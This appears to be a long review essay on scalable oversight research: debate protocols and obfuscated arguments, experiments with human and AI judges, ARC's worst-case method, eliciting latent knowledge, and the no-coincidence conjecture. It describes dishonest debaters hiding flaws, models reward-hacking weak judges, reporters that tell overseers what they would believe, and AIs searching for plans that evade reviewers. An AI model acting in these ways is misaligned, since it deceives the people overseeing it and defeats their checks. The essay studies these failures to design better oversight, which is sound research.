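Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The theorem assumes optimal play and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true count in each disputed range. The best method the paper cites takes roughly 2 to the power of n/2 steps, which is far beyond any computer when n = 300. Training would also have to produce good strategies and preserve them. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they never encounter any, and then become vulnerable when one of them starts lying again.

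The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake on a simple step. People make such mistakes, and they tend to accept weak arguments for what they already believe. Even a judge who is right about 99% of simple claims may give the wrong verdict most of the time if a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the other 1%.

The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The theorem guarantees that the honest side can win when both sides play optimally and the judge is perfect. Once the debaters have limited abilities and the judge makes mistakes, the claim becomes a separate premise, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

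"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment that gave debate some support. Two programs argued about which digit appeared in a picture of handwriting, and an image classifier acted as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels, three chosen by each program. One program argued for the right digit, and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, whereas the judge recognised only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested how programs select true evidence, not whether a judge can detect false statements.

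### When checking is easier than producing

A common argument for human oversight of AI is that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true of many problems in NP, assuming P ≠ NP. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot's backflip, which people can judge even if they couldn't control the robot.

The slogan fails when an answer doesn't come with evidence that is easy to check. An amateur who sees a strong Go program's best move can't tell whether it is good without being about as strong as the program. It is also much easier to write software and claim that it has no security flaws than to confirm the claim, because the checker has to rule out every possible flaw. Anyone who knows where one flaw is can easily refute the claim.

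Debate relies on an opponent to find the flaw in an argument and show it to the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that the opponent may need far more computation to find a false subclaim than the other debater needed to invent the subclaims. Real systems, unlike one with unlimited computing power, can't ignore this difference.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

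Trials with people showed how a dishonest debater could exploit the difference. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. At first, dishonest debaters could avoid giving precise answers or take advantage of ambiguous wording, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. One new rule, meant for AI debaters, lets a system question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the argument has developed since. This makes it hard for the opponent to change the meaning of an earlier statement.

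Barnes and Christiano found no rule that prevents a dishonest debater from making what they call an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument is long and contains an error, but neither side knows where the error is.

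Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is false. An honest debater who knows the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the flaw has a 0.1% chance of challenging the false step. Arranging the steps as a binary tree doesn't help, because the debater has to choose the correct branch at about ten forks to reach the false step, and the chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024. In nearly every debate, the judge will see the dishonest debater successfully defend a true step.

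The judge can't reject a long argument whenever the opponent says it contains a mistake, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. High confidence in each step doesn't justify accepting the whole argument either. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%.

Factoring provides a simple example. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number has no prime factor from 2 up to some number X, and none from X up to its square root. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which, at this split and every later one, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought that an honest debater might be able to expose this trick, but that realistic obfuscated arguments would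 be harder to tell apart from honest ones. As far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. They did not report how often judges accepted these arguments, so the trials show that the tactic is available but not how much it would reduce accuracy.

The PSPACE theorem still holds, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the flaw. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters can do only efficient computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA resembles NP, except that the checker of a proposed proof may make random choices. They expected debate to work for arguments that are short enough to search, or so robust that a wrong conclusion would need many false steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described ways around the problem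 as an area of active research.

### Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by having a debater write out the whole argument. In its simplest protocol, Alice gives all T steps, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find the error by going through the steps in order, so if a flaw is hidden among 1,000 steps, he makes about 1,000 checks and the judge makes one. An honest debater needs roughly T log T steps of computation, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

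This guarantee replaces unlimited computing power with other assumptions. There must be an argument short enough to write out, and a person must be able to check each step. The debaters must accurately predict what a person would decide about any step. The person's decisions must also be right, because the theorem treats human judgement as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when that judgement is wrong on some questions.

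Another version of the theorem lets human judgements vary at random. It assumes that the argument is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the probability of a "yes" at the end changes by at most K × δ. The number of human judgements then grows with K². If small changes at every step can add up, K may be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves no human judgements. Even when K is 1, the formula in the published protocol, 192 × (150K)² × log 100, requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it doesn't show that collecting so many judgements is feasible. A more careful proof could probably reduce the number a great deal. The theorem itself is very unlikely to be wrong, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of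 it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

Having to write out an argument in full is a severe restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning, and too long even for the system to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore returned to branching arguments. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns more the larger Bob's error is. Suppose one subclaim in 1,000 is false and nobody knows which. Bob can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate will almost certainly be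 very close to the truth, so she gains almost nothing.

An honest Alice wins only if some system in the class being trained can answer every subclaim in the argument correctly and the argument is ρ-stable at every split. An argument is ρ-stable at a split if, when each sub-answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being discredited and the conclusion always changes, so ρ = 4. In an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, discrediting one step at random also always changes the conclusion, but each step has only a 1/1,000 chance of being discredited, so ρ = 1,000.

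If the argument has d levels and both conditions hold, an honest Alice can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on almost every question. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep Alice's average earnings down to

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob does more computation. This limit applies even if the argument is unstable. So the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments on average, but it also rejects sound arguments that depend on every step, as most long mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check mathematical subclaims instead.

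The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so each split must have few subclaims. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the right answers and that nobody could run in practice. It therefore shows only that a Bob of limited size exists, and training would still have to find it.

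The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who found and fixed the error became co-authors. Safety proofs can contain unnoticed flaws just as risk estimates can, and this proof, unlike that of the earlier theorem, was not checked by computer.

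The paper by Li and colleagues, which the same three researchers published with Brown-Cohen in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee. Alice states which subclaims are true, and loses at once if the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise Bob chooses a subclaim at random, using probabilities from a standard calculation. If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob catches the error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. This holds for every question and every dishonest strategy, not just on average. With 99 subclaims at each split, ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024. A few thousand debates would therefore very probably expose the error, even though the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

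Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every level, Bob and the judge together need a number of answers proportional to ρᵈ, including those that Bob predicts without asking a person. For a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, they need on the order of 1,000 answers. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano conjectured informally that only small or robust arguments can be trusted, and a version of that conjecture is now a theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single AI system with no opponent, but one of its main results requires a similar kind of robustness.

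### Experiments with models and people

Experiments test the theorems' assumptions about judges and training. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several studies did worse with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This requirement puts consultancy at a disadvantage, so these results may exaggerate the benefit of debate.

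Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made a fairer comparison by letting the adviser defend its own solution in a debate with a critic, which could agree or disagree with it. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no clear difference. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The gap between how well a critic solved problems and how well it checked solutions did not predict where debate would help, which is some evidence against relying on the slogan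 about checking. However, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. In theory, extra rounds expand the class of problems debate can solve from NP to PSPACE, but these tasks may have been too short to need them.

Another experiment used debate as intended, to provide rewards in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques, and the critic got whatever share of the judge's votes the solution lost. The researchers used the right answers only to measure progress. In the baseline, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while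 its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

Honest arguments did not automatically win, though. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy improved even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

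Human judges have also had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the adviser. Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest result, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

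Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could sway judges when the facts stayed the same. In debates about detective stories, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. Across 369 judges, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (plausibly anywhere from about 3 to 14), whether or not that side was right. The experimenters had kept only rewrites that already swayed at least one AI judge, and they gave only one side this advantage. Two well-trained debaters might both use such tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out, but the judge would still be responding to something other than the truth.

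### What proofs and experiments can each find

No experiment could have established Li and colleagues' lower bound, because it covers protocols that nobody has invented yet. Experiments also can't show that a protocol withstands every dishonest strategy, including those of systems far more capable than any available for testing. The theorems show this within their assumptions. The proofs also give experimenters a property to look for in real arguments, which is how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its parts.

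Researchers had already raised the general problem of obfuscated arguments in theory, but it took trials with people to show that debaters could build them in ordinary language. Experiments also showed that the judge preferred long critiques, which no theorem about a perfectly accurate judge could have predicted. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how developers might argue that a system is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate protocol could fail and asks for a proof that the chosen protocol avoids them. Such a proof would need evidence that its conditions hold in practice. The experiments described here don't provide that evidence, since none used the protocols from the theorems about limited debaters. A more direct test would be to plant a single flaw in arguments of increasing length and sensitivity, then measure how often trained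 debaters expose it and how often they defeat sound arguments by mistake.

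## Worst-case reasoning and conjectures at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano helped propose debate and then helped show how it fails when debaters use obfuscated arguments. In 2021, the year he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, he said he normally works this way. He thinks of an algorithm for aligning an AI system, looks for any plausible story in which it fails badly, and repairs or discards it. An algorithm fails badly if the resulting AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if the safety measures make the AI so much weaker that developers would choose something else.

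Most alignment methods depend on what neural networks learn, and nobody knows what future networks will learn. Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever they learned. He acknowledged that this might be impossible, but saw practical advantages in trying, because inventing a failure story is quicker than running an experiment and researchers can use extreme toy cases that are easy to reason about.

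### One round of the method

ARC has worked on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows instead of what people would believe. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. People watching the camera would see nothing wrong, but the AI may well represent the theft internally, because it models the vault to predict what the camera will show.

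A simple proposal is to train a second network, a reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and say whether the diamond is still there. People supply the answers for thousands of cases they are sure about. In the failure story, the reporter learns to predict what a person watching the camera would think and gives that answer. This reporter agrees with an honest one whenever people are right, so the two get the same scores in training. When a thief fools the camera, it reports that the diamond is safe.

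One repair is to give people AI assistants that spot more tricks, and to add these harder cases to the training set. A reporter that imitates an unaided person then gets some answers wrong, but one that imitates a person with assistants still scores perfectly, and it fails when a trick fools the assistants too. By Christiano's standard this repair isn't enough, and the next proposal has to distinguish between reporters by something other than their answers.

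If two reporters give the same answers on every training case, no score based on those answers can distinguish them. That part of the story is as good as proven. The claim that training would produce the imitator is a guess about what networks learn. Christiano's method doesn't require confirming the guess, because any story that could be true counts against a proposal.

### What makes a story plausible

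Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He adds detail until the story contradicts itself or a known fact, or until he is satisfied that someone could fill in the rest. In one story, an AI predicted what its camera would show by simulating physics at the lowest level, in terms that nobody could connect with everyday objects. The story was inconsistent, since a computer can't completely simulate a world that contains it. Christiano then imagined an AI that reasons at a higher level but with concepts alien to people, so nobody could connect its terms with everyday objects either.

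Christiano was open about how informal these judgements are. Sometimes he has an argument that a big enough model could compute something, and sometimes he is "just pretty convinced for heuristic reasons". Rohin Shah objected that one failure story seems to apply to every proposal: the network learns a rule that works in all the situations its developers considered, then misfires in one they didn't. Christiano answered that he would want to know what the rule was and why its misfiring would lead the AI to kill people, but agreed that at some point he has to accept a story without pursuing every detail. Shah liked the method but doubted that anyone without Christiano's intuitions could apply it. In the theory of algorithms, by contrast, the worst case is an exactly defined input, and researchers who disagree about it can settle the matter by calculation.

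Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and attributed his optimism largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Even success would show only that researchers had not thought of a plausible way for the strategy to fail. He expected that a strategy that looked good on paper would still need proofs of its key properties, deliberate attempts to break it, and far more practical than theoretical work.

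### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Other researchers also assume the worst case, but not always for the same reason. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished several reasons that people often confuse.

One reason to consider the worst case is that something may be searching for it, and then its rarity offers little protection. Suppose that ten reviewers check an AI's plans, and that 1% of possible plans contain a danger they would all miss. If the AI picks a plan without regard to the reviewers, the risk is 1%. If it examines 1,000 independent plans, looking for a dangerous one that will get past them, its chance of finding one is more than 99.99%.

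People also expect bad outcomes because they think most of the available options are bad, as in the counting arguments for scheming. In this case, the risk depends on the proportion of options that are bad. If half of the models that training might find are aligned, and training doesn't select for bad ones, the chance of an aligned model is about half. Anyone who confuses this case with the previous one will either dismiss an intelligent adversary because it has few opportunities or treat ordinary training like an adversary.

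Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that is secure under total surveillance is also secure under less. Christiano assumes the worst case mainly for the same reason, and his method does not require anyone to believe that it will happen.

A researcher might also focus on bad scenarios to have the most effect. Shlegeris assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. On this argument, someone who expects things to go well should prepare for worlds that are worse than expected, but someone who is almost certain of catastrophe should prepare for better ones, which is the opposite of worst-case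 thinking.

Finally, many unlikely failures can add up. A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one. Calling a particular failure far-fetched is a reasonable objection if the argument is about what most models are like, but it misses the point if the failure is one of a hundred or is assumed for the sake of generality.

### Conceivable failures and likely ones

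The obvious objection to Christiano's method is that being able to imagine a failure is weak evidence that it is likely. One commenter observed that most possible designs for a bridge would fall down, yet anyone could make money by betting that new bridges will stay up. Another replied that this works only because engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody could yet do the same for a powerful AI. The reply is fair, but it relies on the state of engineering knowledge rather than on the failure stories.

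Christiano's better defence is that the method is for choosing research directions, not for forecasting. He wrote in 2021 that he didn't know whether or when his failure story about training on human feedback would come true, only that it was plausible enough to justify looking for something better. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he separately forecasts a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If he treated plausible failure stories as predictions, he would have given a much higher figure.

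However, choosing a research direction also involves judging probabilities. If no method can handle the worst case, and the typical case is fairly mild, effort spent on the worst case is mostly wasted. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, told Shlegeris that most such assumptions make the problem impossible. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would hold up as AI improves.

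### Heuristic arguments

The vault problem led ARC to look for a way to examine a network's workings as well as its answers. If researchers had an explanation of why the camera usually shows a diamond, they could check whether a new picture shows one for the same reason. A photograph placed in front of the lens would produce the same picture for a different reason. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides this plan into formalising what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case is "because of" a given explanation. It describes finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

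In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a formal approach based on "heuristic arguments", which estimate a quantity by treating things as independent until someone points out a connection. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an AI whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure gives reason to treat the conditions as independent, the estimated probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such a rare event by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

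Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong when someone adds a true fact. For example, learning that the first two conditions always occur together raises the estimate a million-fold, to 10⁻¹². These estimates are therefore trustworthy only if someone can explain every important connection. A network full of inexplicable connections would make the plan fail, so ARC needed a reason to think that such networks don't exist.

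### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, most mathematicians would expect an explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman turned this idea into an exact statement about circuits.

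The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take in 3n bits and put out 3n bits, with a different output for every input. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. The probability that none does is roughly

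(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and by chance about a million of them should produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The probability that none does is about 10 to the power of −455,000. Neyman suggests circuits with n² layers of n small gates, and there are fewer than 10 to the power of 70,000 of those at this size. So even one circuit with property P would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every other circuit with the property also has it for a reason.

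More exactly, the conjecture is that there is an efficient checking algorithm V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept. The advice is no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, but it need not be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, and each violates P with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so such a circuit has P by chance about 37% of the time. V must accept every circuit that has P, so the fact that the first n bits never change has to be enough for V to accept, even though most circuits of this kind lack P.

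The allowance for error is essential. For any logical formula with n variables, one can build a circuit that leaves its input alone when the formula is true of the first n bits and flips the last n bits when it is false. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula is never true. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the advice would therefore serve as a short proof that a formula is never true. The claim that such proofs always exist is written NP = coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is false. Neyman agrees, but thinks the 99% requirement is much easier to meet because nearly all random circuits look random. V can accept any circuit that looks odd, for instance because it uses one type of gate too often, without deciding whether the oddity produces property P.

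### Evidence and attempts at refutation

ARC arrived at this statement through a process much like Christiano's. An early version was about circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed because V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs, and because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output. Another version, about counting triangles in random networks of points and lines, turned out to be provable. The team judged that setting too simple to be informative, so the proof lends little support to the version about circuits.

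The main argument for the conjecture is still Gowers's intuition. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher also reports that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with property P had it for very obvious reasons. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because at n = 3 a random shuffle of the inputs has the property about once in 10,000 tries, which is unusual but not outrageous. According to the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

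One critic there argued that some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before breaking, that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that it would be a coincidence if no statement combined the two. ARC answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument and needn't be a proof. The critic replied that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, such as the fact that some program runs for exactly 100 steps. Jacob Hilton, who is now ARC's vice-president of research, answered that such facts aren't surprising enough to count. Ten bits can specify 1,024 cases, so an event with a 1% chance should happen in about ten of them. The conjecture covers only events too unlikely to be expected in any of the available cases. Hilton's reply answers the critic's examples, but it doesn't show that every event that unlikely has a short explanation.

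Another commenter argued that nobody could ever prove a counterexample. Refuting the conjecture would require an infinite family of circuits that have property P but no short advice, and a proof that they all have P would itself serve as the advice. That does seem to rule out presenting such a family together with a proof that its circuits have P. But the reply pointed out that a mathematician might prove that every V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

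*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This could count against the conjecture, since anyone who doubts the stronger versions must doubt either the original or the assumption. A commenter on the post saw no reason why the assumption should be true. The conjecture appears to remain open.

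Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of the conjecture about neural networks. To call a network's behaviour a coincidence, one needs to know what a random network would do. They found that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function does not average zero, and the outputs of a deep random ReLU network become more and more alike. Subtracting about 0.4 from the function fixes this. They propose these networks as a new setting for the conjecture, where the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They do not say whether they expect the conjecture to hold there.

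### Progress in 2026

ARC had stopped working on the conjecture directly and moved to a related goal, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The principle states that, for any network, a suitable explanation would allow an estimate at least as accurate with the same computation, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights. *Competing with sampling* notes that the first version was flawed because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The repaired version therefore requires good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network.

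The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports success for one class of networks, simple layered ones with random weights. The method starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates approximate statistics for each layer in turn, without ever running the network. When the network's width n is large enough, the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling for similar accuracy. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, but it often took longer to run because the code was unoptimised. It also estimated the probabilities of some events that were too rare for sampling to detect. The Alignment Research Center has since announced a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks.

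These results make progress on estimation, but they barely test the no-coincidence conjecture, because a random network has no special structure for the method to explain. The hard case is a trained network, whose structure makes it useful and possibly dangerous. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

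David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he argues that any explanation has to accept some facts without explaining them, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But an explanation that can do this might also accept, without explaining it, that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, and so could miss deception. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything about the computation itself and to accept only simple facts about the data. For example, an explanation should predict how much less often a chess-playing model wins after losing its queen, and should do so more accurately than an estimate from playing out the games. This makes the aim clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious.

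### What a proof or a refutation would change

*A computational no-coincidence principle* describes ARC's belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the whole agenda. Christiano divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he puts at "less than 50-50".

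A proof of the conjecture would support only the first bet, because it would show that short advice exists but not how to find it. Cryptography gives a reason to worry that finding it could be hard. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code except what the program does. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, since the advice could reveal how someone scrambled the program. But if they are right, an explanation can exist that no one could find efficiently from the finished program alone. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network throughout training and building up the explanation as the structure forms.

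Suppose the first bet has a 90% chance of being right, and the second has a 40% chance if the first is. The chance that both are right is 36%. Proving the first bet would raise this only to 40%, while refuting it would reduce it to zero. There may never be a proof. Neyman suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because they can't rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. The best evidence might then be a particular V that nobody manages to fool.

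However, a refutation might not defeat the first bet. The conjecture requires V to succeed on every circuit with property P, so for each V, a refutation might need only a few peculiar circuits on which V fails, and training might never produce them. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore go too far when they write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and people should expect them inside AI models. Applying a refutation to real networks would require a further premise about training, just as applying a proof would. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to lose faith in its approach and change direction, but that the group would revise the statement if it failed for some irrelevant reason. That is sensible, provided that ARC doesn't treat every refutation as irrelevant.

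Evidence about the second bet may arrive sooner. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. An efficient method for explaining even a small trained network would be better evidence about the agenda's prospects than a proof that explanations exist.

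## How mathematicians and computer scientists treat unproved claims

ARC's conjecture about coincidences is stated exactly, unlike most conjectures about AI. Mathematicians take exactness for granted, and they have also developed habits for deciding how far to trust a claim that nobody has proved. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Riemann calling the conjecture "very probable" and putting off the search for a proof because his immediate purpose didn't need one. Most number theorists came to agree that it was very probable long before anyone had a proof.

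### Evidence before proof

The mathematician George Pólya described these habits in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). The basic step is to derive a consequence from the conjecture and check it. If the consequence is false, so is the conjecture. If it is true, the conjecture becomes more credible, but the gain is large only if the consequence would otherwise have been surprising. The consequence is certain to hold if the conjecture is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that it would hold if the conjecture were false. If that probability is one in ten, confirming the consequence multiplies the odds of the conjecture by ten, but if it is 99.9%, the odds hardly change.

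Checking more cases of an unproved claim soon adds little evidence. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, described a project that used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸, which took more than 240,000 hours of processor time. theHigherGeometer admired the engineering but wrote that the result "was never in doubt". Less formal calculations had already verified the hypothesis to a height about 30,000 times greater.

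A heuristic model can support a conjecture better than another million checked cases. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If primes fell at random with that density, an even number near two million would be a sum of two primes in roughly 10⁶/14.5², or about 4,750 ways. Larger numbers would have even more, so an exception among them would be extraordinarily unlikely. The primes aren't random, so this isn't a proof, but the model explains why the conjecture held in every case checked and predicts roughly how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes.

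Mathematicians also give a conjecture some credit for surviving attempts to disprove it. How much credit it deserves depends on whether the methods tried would have been likely to disprove it if it were false. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, so the conjecture had survived for nearly 80 years.

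### The Mertens conjecture

A mathematical claim can hold in the first ten quadrillion cases and still be false. One example concerns a quantity called M(n), which is a sum over the whole numbers from 1 to n. A number divisible by the square of a prime contributes 0. Any other number contributes +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For n = 10 the total is −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had a table of values up to 10,000, conjectured that M(n) always stays between −√n and √n for n above 1. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their proof was indirect, and nobody has yet found a particular n for which the conjecture fails.

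Here the heuristic model was a better guide than the data. If the +1s and −1s were coin tosses, the total would usually be about as large as √n. It would exceed any fixed multiple of √n infinitely often, but it would not keep exceeding a slightly higher power of n, such as n to the power 0.51. Riemann's hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every power above one half, the size of M(n) eventually stays below n to that power. The model therefore supported Riemann's hypothesis, which remains unproved, and counted against Mertens's conjecture, which has been disproved.

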